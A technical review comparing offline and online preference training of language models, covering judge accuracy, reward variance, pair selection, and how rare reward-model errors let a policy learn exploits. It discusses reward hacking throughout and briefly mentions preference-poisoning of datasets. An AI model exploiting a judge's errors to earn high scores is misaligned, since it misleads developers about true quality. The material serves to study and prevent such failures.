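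How much the order of the data matters depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the winner of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The ordinary offline dataset still did worse, except on the chatbot comparisons. With larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, shuffled data also recovered more of online training's advantage on two of the three tasks tested, while the gap for ordinary offline data closed more slowly. A wider variety of responses may therefore explain more of the gap with other losses or at larger scales than it did in the main experiment.

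The models were small even for 2024, and the researchers caution that stronger models might behave differently. The learned judge was also unusually favourable to online training, because it came from the same model family as the gold judge and was trained on its labels. In the NVIDIA experiment described earlier, a weaker judge removed most of the benefit of online training. The DeepMind judge had a slight bias based on the order of the two responses, which online training readily exploited, so the researchers had to compare each pair in both orders. The experiment shows that offline training can lose even with better labels, but online training won only after the researchers corrected this bias.

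### Why a judge can be easier to learn than a policy

Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is fundamentally important. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why such sampling helps, since the learned judge adds no information about human preferences beyond what the stored pairs contain.

One proposed explanation is that recognising a good response can be simpler than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, so a limited set of labels may be enough to train a good judge but not to train a good policy directly. Online training then searches for a policy that does well by the judge's simple rule, while offline training has to find one from the labels alone, among many more possibilities. This could explain why the two methods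 perform differently despite the proof that RLHF and DPO share a solution under ideal conditions, since the proof does not account for how networks favour simple rules when data are limited.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarization with 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. The judge started from the same model as the policy, with one layer added to produce a score, and learned from the same human labels. They sampled 25 summaries per request, had the judge rank them, and trained the policy on the best and worst with the DPO loss. They call this online training, but the policy generated all the summaries in one batch, so it is closer to training in rounds with only one round. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's summaries with human-written ones.

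| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% |
| One round with the learned judge, from the starting model | 56.1% |
| One offline pass, then one round with the learned judge | 59.3% |

The last two recipes, two passes of offline DPO and one pass followed by a round with the judge, used the same human labels and the same number of training steps. Adding the judge improved the result by about seven points.

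If the explanation is right, the advantage should vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, adding an online round after offline training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. On another task, the true score depended on how many words a summary shared with a hidden reference summary in the same order. The online round changed that score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358. This second task is weaker evidence because no judge can work out the exact wording of a hidden text. The learned judge may have been inaccurate, and a poor judge would remove the benefit under almost any theory.

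Two findings give more direct evidence that the judge's task is simpler. When judges picked the best of several summaries, a judge much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of the same size. A separate judge predicted held-out labels better than a DPO policy trained on the same pairs.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the human-labelled dataset with pairs of the starting model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, which also did the final evaluation. Offline DPO then reached a win rate of 56.8%, and a round of training from the starting model with a learned judge reached 58.8%, so the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of matching the responses more closely to the policy from the effect of training on the evaluator's own preferences. A round after offline training still raised the win rate to 65.2%, although some of that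 gain may come from the extra training steps.

The argument implies that offline training may need more labels than training a judge does, even when none of the labels is biased. However, a simple rule is useful only if it matches what people want, and some simple rules, such as preferring longer answers, may not.

### What the stored pairs leave undetermined

Suppose the ideal policy answers the Paris question with the cathedral recommendation 60% of the time, the countryside one 30% of the time, and something else 10% of the time. If the dataset contains only the first two answers, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives them 6% and 3% of the time, and writes nonsense the other 91%, has the same loss.

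Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general result for a perfect judge. The loss fixes the proportions among the stored responses, but not their total probability or how the policy divides the remaining probability. Real policies rarely write nonsense 91% of the time, because training starts from a sensible model and similar responses share parameters. In one of the paper's experiments, a training step on a single pair also raised the probability of a response similar to the chosen one. On a full dataset, these side effects interact, and many chosen responses become less likely, as they did at DeepMind.

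Online training can correct a policy that starts to write nonsense, because the judge scores the policy's own responses and can mark the nonsense down. This works only if the judge can distinguish nonsense from good responses, so the correction depends on the judge rather than on which responses the dataset contains.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that makes this difference precise. To guarantee a good policy, offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the dataset represents every kind of response the policy could write. Online RLHF needs only local coverage, of the responses that policies close to the reference model write, because it can measure the KL penalty directly on the policy's own responses. Offline training never samples those responses, so the policy can move far from the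 reference model where the dataset has no pairs.

Coverage probably explains only part of the gap between offline and online training. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a KL penalty measured on fresh samples to DPO does not completely close the gap. They also found a gap when both methods used the same form of regularization.

### Chance errors on rarely compared responses

A dataset may contain thousands of comparisons between ordinary answers and only one involving an unusual kind. With no other labels to average out a random error, one wrong label can decide how the policy treats that kind of answer. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) describes two ways this misleads offline training, neither of which requires a biased judge. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response wins its few comparisons by chance, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good response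 loses by chance, and training suppresses something the starting model did well.

They prove that both errors can occur in small examples with three possible responses and true quality between 0 and 1. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, so when two responses differ by one point, it prefers the worse one 27% of the time. In the example where a poor response looks good, the data cover the best response well, but DPO still has at least a 9.9% chance of producing a policy whose average quality is more than 0.15 below the best available. That figure is the 37% chance that the poor response appears in exactly one comparison, multiplied by the 27% chance that it wins.

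The guarantee holds for any number of comparisons, which is possible only if the poor response becomes rarer as the dataset grows. This is somewhat realistic, because a larger dataset of real text also contains more kinds of response that appear only once. In the example of a good response that looks poor, training starts from the best policy and has the same minimum chance of making it more than 0.1 worse.

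Raising $\beta$ does not prevent either error in DPO. When a response has won its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the model favors that response more, however strong the penalty. The penalty also does not depend on how many comparisons support a change, so a change supported by a single label is penalized in the same way as one supported by a thousand.

### Training cautiously where comparisons are few

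To deal with poor responses that look good, Rashidinejad and Tian train the policy against pessimistic scores, the least favourable ones that still fit the labels reasonably well. A response with one lucky win gains little, since a low score fits a single label almost as well as a high one. In practice, their method, POWER, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l|x)}{|y_l|}+\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)+\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}\right],$$

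where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The part inside $\sigma$ compares the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, with a small adjustment for their lengths. The final term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, and $\eta$ sets its strength. DPO has no such term, which is why it can succeed while both probabilities fall.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER competes with the best policy that the dataset covers well, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. Given enough data and a large enough $\eta$, POWER finds the best policy in their example of a lucky poor response. But it loses more than 0.2 in quality in the example of an unlucky good response, because pessimism doesn't help a good response that the data wrongly show as bad.

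To address that error, they let the labels change during training. Each label starts at its stored value and gradually moves towards the value at which its pair would no longer affect the policy. If a comparison is common, the policy learns the observed preference before the label reaches that value. For rare comparisons, the label reaches it before the policy has changed much, so the policy roughly keeps the starting model's preference. The combined method is called POWER-DL, where DL stands for "dynamic labels".

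The tests of this method used Llama-3-8B models and two sets of requests, HelpSteer2 with about 7,000 pairs and UltraFeedback with about 61,000. In one version of each test, a base model learned from the existing pairs. In the other, an instruction-tuned model generated new responses and a reward model chose the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests. SimPO is an earlier variant of DPO that also averages over tokens and has no reference model.

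| Pairs | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 8.0% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, newly generated | 33.4% | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, newly generated | 33.4% | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL did best in every row. It led DPO by up to 13 points, but not all of that lead is due to caution, because POWER-DL also makes other changes. SimPO shares several of those changes, so it is a fairer comparison, and POWER-DL led it by 2.6 to 6.2 points. Rashidinejad and Tian also expected larger gains on existing pairs, where the responses match the starting model less well. On this benchmark, that was true for HelpSteer2, where the lead over DPO was 13.0 points on existing pairs and 6.3 on new ones, but not for UltraFeedback,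 where the leads were 4.5 and 4.8. The method clearly improves offline training, but these results only partly support the idea that it does so by correcting errors on rare responses.

### How selecting pairs can bring in exploits

Exploits can enter a fixed dataset because developers often use the judge to decide which responses to store, as in the tests with newly generated pairs. They sample several candidates for each request, score them with a reward model, and store the highest-scored candidate as the chosen response and the lowest-scored one as the rejected response.

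Suppose 0.1% of the policy's responses are exploits that the judge ranks above everything else. If the developer samples only two responses per request, about 0.2% of the chosen responses are exploits. With $n$ candidates, the share is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which is 0.5% for 5 candidates, 6.2% for 64 and 18% for 200. The judge has not become any worse, and it labels the responses only once. Choosing the best of 64 simply gives it many more opportunities to find its own mistakes. Every one of these pairs also tells the policy to prefer the exploit, so the errors form a consistent bias.

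Selection does make exploits easier to notice. A random sample of 400 responses would contain an exploit less than half the time, whereas 400 responses, each chosen from 64 candidates, would contain about 25 exploits. A developer who builds pairs this way should read the chosen responses, especially the highest-scored ones.

Larger pools of candidates have made policies worse in practice, though apparently for a different reason. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of candidates per request from 5 to 200 for four Llama and Mistral models. Training on the highest- and lowest-scored candidates stopped improving results consistently, and some models got worse. The main problem was the rejected response, which usually gave better results when it scored about two standard deviations below the average for its request than when it was the worst of all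 200. Pairs with the most extreme contrast gave the lowest training loss but not the best policies, which the researchers take as a possible sign of overfitting.

When Xiao and colleagues took the rejected response from only five candidates, choosing the best response from a larger pool improved the policy up to a point. If the top-ranked responses had mostly been exploits, which score well only because of the reward model's mistakes, quality should have fallen. Either the 200 samples included few exploits, or the language model that evaluated the results made the same mistakes as the reward model.

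The same experiments show how much pair selection can matter when the judge and the candidates stay fixed. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response about two standard deviations above the average with one about two below gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 34.6% when the rejected response was only slightly worse than the chosen one.

Developers who get their response pairs from elsewhere have less control over how they are chosen, and an untrusted supplier can deliberately corrupt a fixed dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this risk.

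## Judge accuracy on responses that change during training

In online training, the policy generates the responses, so the developer doesn't have to assemble a dataset of them or trust someone else's. But the judge must be accurate on responses that did not exist when the developer trained or tested it. It can fail at this even before the policy finds an exploit, because a judge can rank one model's writing well and another's badly.

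### On-policy and off-policy accuracy

A judge's accuracy is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. Write $r$ for the judge's score, $r^*$ for true quality and $D$ for the source of the pairs. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(r)=\Pr_{(y,y')\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

A judge's accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of $D$. On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs that the current policy has written, so it can change with every update to the policy. Off-policy accuracy is measured on responses from elsewhere, such as a stored dataset or a public benchmark.

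In the DeepMind experiment that compared online with offline training, Tang and colleagues took the pairs that an online run generated over 4,000 steps and measured how often the learned judge agreed with the gold judge at each stage. The learned judge became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the stored pairs, but it still ranked the new pairs much better than the trained policies did when the researchers used them as judges. The policies ranked their own responses no better than chance, so they could not have replaced the learned judge later in the run.

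Accuracy may have fallen because the judge was less able to assess the new kinds of response, or because the pairs became harder to rank. A policy that has learned to answer consistently will often write two responses of similar quality, which are harder for any judge to rank. The measurement doesn't distinguish between these causes, though retraining the judge is a more obvious remedy for the first.

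A developer who wants to know whether an online judge is still accurate has to keep checking it against trusted labels, and each check needs a fair number of them. With 400 human-labelled pairs at each of two points in a run, a fall in accuracy from 66% to 59% is only about two standard errors.

### Five judges trained on different pairs

A judge's benchmark score can poorly predict its on-policy accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by training five judges that differed only in where their training pairs came from. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that the researchers had first trained to imitate good answers. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the gold judge and supplied all the preference labels.

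The researchers trained the judges on about 33,000 requests from the UltraFeedback dataset and kept about 8,000 others for training the policy. The policy wrote all the training pairs for the first judge, and the pairs for 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the requests for the others. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. The last column of the table gives reward variance, which the next part explains.

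| Training pairs written by the policy | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

Most benchmarks measure off-policy accuracy, and a developer who chose by that measure would pick the last judge, which scores highest at 76.2%, and rank the judge with the best on-policy accuracy at the bottom. On the responses it would have to score in training, the last judge is right only 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

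The first judge, at 66.0% accuracy, gives training nearly twice the net push in the right direction that the last judge gives at 58.7%, because wrong verdicts cancel right ones. Per 100 pairs, the first judge gives a net of 32 right verdicts (66 minus 34), and the last gives a net of 17.4 (58.7 minus 41.3). This assumes that the errors are random, which is the more favorable assumption. Razin and colleagues found that judges with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly in training and tended to lead to exploitation.

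The mixture with 75% of pairs from the policy seems the best compromise. Compared with the first judge, it loses 0.4 points of on-policy accuracy and gains about 10 points of off-policy accuracy. That gain might help once the policy starts to write differently, but the experiment can't confirm this because the researchers measured on-policy accuracy only on the starting policy. Even a judge trained entirely on the starting policy's responses could become less accurate later, as the DeepMind judge did.

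### Reward variance

Ranking responses correctly is still not enough when an online method uses the judge's numerical scores. The scores must also differ noticeably between responses that the policy is likely to write. Reward variance measures this for a given request $x$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

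Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them.

Suppose the policy has three possible answers to the Paris question. The cathedral answer is best, the countryside answer is second, and the third is nonsense. The policy writes each of the first two about half the time and the nonsense once in a million attempts. One judge scores the three answers 1, 0 and −1. Another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both judges rank the answers correctly and use the same range of scores, but the reward variance is 0.25 with the first judge and about 0.0001 with the second. The second judge uses nearly all of its range to separate the two good answers from nonsense that the policy hardly ever writes.

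In a simple policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the first gradient step changes each number in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. For the cathedral answer, this product is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ with the first judge and $0.5\times0.01=0.005$ with the second, so the change is 50 times smaller with the second judge.

Real language models are more complicated, but Razin and colleagues prove that the problem remains. The time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows in proportion to

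$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound holds for both the judge's own score and true quality, however accurate the judge is. The main difficulty in the proof is ruling out a slow start followed by sudden acceleration. When reward variance is low, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly either.

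The KL penalty adds a further problem, which more training doesn't solve. With $\beta=0.1$, the first judge's one-point lead for the cathedral answer makes the optimal odds 22,000 to 1, as calculated earlier. The second judge's lead of 0.02 makes them only 1.2 to 1, because the penalty outweighs such a small difference in score.

Multiplying the second judge's scores by 50 would restore the gap between the two good answers but also stretch the gap between the good answers and the nonsense from about 2 to about 100. One rare sample could then cause a huge update. Razin and colleagues warn more generally that when the true gradient is small, estimates from a few samples may be mostly noise, which scaling amplifies. In their preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the results. They suggest that training judges to leave larger margins between responses might work better, but they did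 not test this.

This demand comes from using scores rather than from training online. Offline DPO and the online version that Guo and colleagues ran both record only which response won, so either could use the second judge's rankings without loss. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge, however close its scores are, is always optimal for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

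### Perfect rankings and slow training

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues built a judge with perfect accuracy and low reward variance. They divided the gold judge's scores by 1,000 on half of the requests, which left every ranking unchanged. They then rescaled all the judges so that each judge's scores had the same overall spread across 5,000 responses from the starting policy.

On this scale, reward variance is roughly the fraction of total variation that is between responses to the same request. The rest is between requests and doesn't help the policy learn what to write. The altered judge had a reward variance of 0.111. The gold judge's reward variance was 0.256, lower than for any of the five imperfect judges, so about three quarters of the variation in its scores was between requests.

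The researchers trained the policy with each judge for up to three passes through the requests. True quality rose much more slowly with the altered judge than with less accurate judges. Early in training, one of the imperfect judges produced a better policy than the gold judge, although the gold judge defined true quality. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the policies that learned from imperfect judges stopped improving sooner and their true quality could start to fall.

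The altered judge is an artificial case. It gave almost no guidance on half of the requests, so slow progress is not surprising, although the researchers report similar trends with other fractions and divisors. The gold judge's slow start is better evidence that the problem can arise unintentionally.

Early in training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, compared with −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. The average of the two had a higher correlation than either, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of judges, and the correlation for accuracy is negative in large part because of the altered judge, which was perfectly accurate but produced slow progress. In the variations that used a smaller policy, the correlation for reward variance alone fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. The average did better in every variation, but its correlation ranged from 0.29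 to 0.89. Developers therefore have good reason to check both properties, but they have no reliable formula for combining them.

### Different judges for different policies

Since on-policy accuracy and reward variance both depend on what the policy writes, the best judge for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues prove this for an extreme case in which one judge gives a high score to a single excellent response and the same low score to everything else, and a second judge does the same for a different excellent response. A policy that almost never writes the second response learns quickly from the first judge and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that almost never writes the first response.

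They then tested four public reward models on three small policies. The table shows the gain in true quality, as measured by the gold judge, and each reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard off-policy benchmark. "Imitation" means the researchers first trained the policy on good answers, and "Instruct" is the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

| Judge | RewardBench | Pythia-1B, imitation | Llama-3.2-1B, imitation | Llama-3.2-1B Instruct |
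|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy has a different best judge, and the judge with the highest RewardBench score is best for only one policy. For the second policy, it does worse than a judge that scores 16 points lower on the benchmark.

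The pattern is less clear in the researchers' other runs. With three policies of about 3 billion parameters, the judge with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gain every time, although its lead on one policy was within the margin of error. When the researchers repeated the test on the smaller policies with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the four judges performed almost equally on the second policy. So the best judge can depend on the policy, but a high benchmark score is still useful evidence. A short trial with the actual policy would be a safer way to choose.

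### Telling slow learning from exploitation

Low reward variance and low accuracy cause different failures. With low reward variance, the judge's scores and true quality both rise slowly. The developer wastes computing time, but stopping early only forgoes further improvement. With low accuracy, the judge's scores may rise quickly while true quality lags or falls, and further training can make the policy worse.

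RM-Gemma-2B, the weakest judge on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for all three small policies and the lowest on-policy accuracy. On Pythia-1B, it produced the largest rise in the judge's own score (0.474) but the smallest gain in true quality (0.108). GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised its own score less (0.322) and true quality more (0.176). True quality still improved with RM-Gemma-2B, so over this short run the judge made training less efficient but did not harm the policy.

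A developer can notice slow learning without new labels, because the judge's average score barely moves. Exploitation is harder to notice, because the average keeps rising, which looks like success. Only an independent check, such as the gold judge in the NVIDIA experiment, reveals it.

Accuracy also affects how far the policy must move to reach a given quality. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate judges usually reached the same true quality at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. If a judge's accuracy falls with distance from the starting policy, moving less keeps the policy closer to the responses on which the judge is reliable. A slow but accurate judge may therefore be the better choice for a developer who can train for longer.

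### Judges and responses from newer models

A policy also changes when a developer replaces it with a newer model but keeps the old judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects the judge's accuracy. The judges were trained on pairs of solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems, one that reached the known answer and one that did not. The older models that wrote the first set of solutions solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer models that wrote the second set solved 42% to 50%. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style.

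Training each of three base models with each of three methods produced nine judges. All nine were less accurate on the newer models' solutions than on the older models', by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for the method that combined imitation of correct verdicts with DPO. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it chooses correctly in both orders, so these figures are lower than ordinary accuracy.

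| Judge's base model | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Part of the drop occurred because the newer pairs were harder to judge, not because the judges' training was outdated. The same base models, without any training as judges, were also 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the newer solutions. The DeepMind measurement left this possibility open. The problems were the same in both sets, but a stronger model's wrong solution is probably more convincing.

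The gain from retraining is a cleaner measure of what the old judges lacked, because it compares two judges on the same test pairs. Training on the newer models' solutions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In six of the nine cases, the retrained judge did better on the newer solutions than the old judge did on the older ones. Judges trained by imitation alone gained the least, and two of them stayed well below their earlier level. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, both the drops (0.1 to 1.8 points) and the gains from retraining (1.3 to 4.4 points) were smaller, so how quickly a judge goes out of date depends on the subject.

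Updating an old judge was less effective than training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave three of the old judges one more pass of training on newer solutions. The updated judges' scores on newer solutions were 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points higher than the old ones', but judges trained from the base model scored another 3.7 to 4.3 points higher. These raw scores do not support the paper's conclusion that, for two of the three judges, starting again from the base model had little advantage over updating. The update ran for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for the new judges, so a longer one might have closed more of the gap.

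Retraining was easy to supervise here because a program could check the final answers, and the researchers used 70,000 pairs for each mathematics judge. For a task such as giving travel advice, a developer would need people or a stronger judge to label new pairs each time the policy had changed enough to require retraining the judge.

Unfamiliar requests also reduced accuracy, sometimes by more than unfamiliar responses did. The judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on mathematics problems absent from their training than on new solutions to familiar problems. The requests in online training are usually fixed in advance, so a developer can often avoid this loss by including responses to them in the judge's training pairs. Razin and colleagues kept the requests used to train the judge separate from those used to train the policy, so their on-policy accuracies may be lower than a developer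 could achieve.

Unlike a policy in online training, the newer models in the mathematics study had not trained against the judges that scored them. The drops in judge accuracy that Singh and colleagues measured may therefore understate the loss during an online run.

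## Why rare judge errors matter more in online training

Online training makes the policy produce more of the responses that the judge overrates, so an error too rare at the start to affect any measure of accuracy can still do great harm. A judge that is right about almost everything the policy first writes can end up rewarding mostly bad responses.

### How a rare error takes over the optimum

The optimum described earlier multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and then rescales. Suppose the judge scores exploits one point above all other responses, which it scores equally. If exploits make up a share $p$ of the reference model's responses, their share at the optimum is

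$$s=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| Exploits at the start | Share at $\beta=0.2$ | Share at $\beta=0.1$ | Share at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | under 0.0001% | 0.002% | 33% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the one-in-a-million exploit reaches only 2% of responses. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, from about 22,000 to about 485 million, and the exploit then accounts for almost all responses. Doubling the exploit's lead has the same effect.

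An exploit that starts with probability $p$ needs a lead of about $\beta\ln(1/p)$ to make up half of the policy's responses. At $\beta=0.1$, that is 0.7 points for an exploit that starts at one in a thousand responses, and only twice that, 1.4 points, for one that starts at one in a million.

The example leaves out competition from good responses, which a useful judge also scores highly. If most responses are good and score only half a point below the exploits, the shares at $\beta=0.1$ are those in the table's first results column. A judge that gives good responses high scores is therefore safer than one that gives them middling scores, even if both overrate the same exploit.

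### Average error and worst-case error

Before training, the judge in this example would look excellent. If exploits make up 0.1% of responses and the judge makes no other mistakes, it ranks 99.8% of the reference model's pairs correctly. Theoretical work often averages errors in a similar way. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), for instance, measures a reward model's training error as

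$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r^*$ is true quality and the responses come from the reference model. If the judge overrates exploits by one point, $L$ is 0.001. Averaged over the responses of the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$, the same squared error is 0.96.

The two averages differ because they weight the same errors by different policies' probabilities. If the judge's scores span a range of $\Delta$, the optimum can make a response at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times more likely than the reference model does, so

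$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[|r-r^*|\big]\;\le\;e^{\Delta/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[|r-r^*|\big].$$

With a range of one point and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Guaranteeing an average error below 0.1 after training would require an average error below about 4.5 in a million before training. To be 95% confident that one-point errors were that rare, a developer would need about 660,000 trusted labels on the reference model's responses, with no exploits among them.

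The worst-case error, the largest amount by which the judge overrates any response, would give a better guarantee because it doesn't depend on which policy writes the responses. But it can't be measured by sampling, since the worst response may never appear in the sample.

Checking on-policy accuracy during training helps, but the figure can mislead. In the example, accuracy falls from 99.8% to 50% when exploits make up half of the policy's responses, because half of all pairs then contain one exploit and one ordinary response. When exploits reach 96% of responses, most pairs contain two exploits. If the judge ranks those pairs correctly, its accuracy recovers to about 92%, even though nearly everything the policy writes is bad.

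Best-of-$n$ sampling applies less pressure, since choosing the best of $n$ responses can multiply an exploit's share by at most $n$. But *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that it suffers from reward hacking (exploitation of the judge's errors) when $n$ is large and the reward model is imperfect. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to that paper's use of squared error, since multiplying all scores by a constant changes the squared error but not which response wins. It proves that best-of-$n$ is optimal when the judge is close to the truth in pairwise win rates. The criticism is fair, but pairwise error is also an average. If 0.1% of responses are exploits that the judge wrongly prefers, the pairwise error is only about 0.2%. The chance that the candidates include an exploit is then 0.4% when $n$ is 4 and 63% when $n$ is 1,000.

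### How much the KL penalty protects

If training moves every response to exploits that initially had probability $p$, the KL divergence from the starting policy is $\ln(1/p)$. This is 6.9 for an exploit that starts at one in a thousand and 13.8 for one at one in a million. Rarity therefore gives some protection, but the required divergence grows slowly as exploits become rarer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a more extreme case, in which the judge's errors have no upper limit. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can copy the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally write a response with an extremely high score. Its average score can be arbitrarily high while its true quality barely changes, and no KL penalty prevents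 this because the policy's KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero.

The result is better when errors are light-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much rarer. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, because there are always better responses that outscore the judge's mistakes. The example above breaks these conditions because its exploits are bad by definition and no good response scores as highly. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

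Two reward models tested for heavy tails gave scores that mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot for Starling-7B on random text was ambiguous. A search for token sequences that Starling would overrate found one that scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33, but Llama-2-7B-chat was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used the sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average score at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered short sequences on one model, so it doesn't rule out exploits that a policy would be more likely to write.

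Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the judge's scores to a fixed range prevents the extreme case. It doesn't prevent the takeover in the table, where the exploit leads by only one point.

### How many chances each kind of training gives an exploit

The argument so far concerns the optimum, which offline and online training share under ideal conditions. In practice, an exploit can influence training only if the policy generates it or the dataset contains it, and the two kinds of training differ greatly in how many responses the judge labels.

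A fixed dataset of 60,000 random pairs contains 120,000 responses. If 0.1% of them are exploits, the dataset contains about 120, and DPO learns to prefer each one over its partner. If only one response in a million is an exploit, the expected number is 0.12, so there is an 89% chance that the dataset contains none and the judge's error has no direct effect. At the same rate, an online run of ten million responses would contain about ten exploits even if training never made them more common. Each one that gets a high score makes similar responses slightly more likely, which raises the expected number in later batches.

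Ten million responses is a large but realistic number. Guo and colleagues' online DPO run used about three million. The study of reasoning judges described below used between 1.2 million and 9.8 million, depending on whether its stated batch size counts responses or requests.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) distinguishes overfitting in DPO, which is a failure to generalize from the dataset, from the problem in reinforcement learning, where exploration produces unfamiliar responses that the reward model may overrate.

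### Which exploits a policy finds

Ten appearances may not be enough for an exploit to spread. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured what it takes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a language model checking each answer against the correct one. Some judges of this kind accept certain kinds of empty answer, and the researchers studied 14 known patterns.

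The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each request and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Before training, the researchers calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses it should earn in the first step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,a,$$

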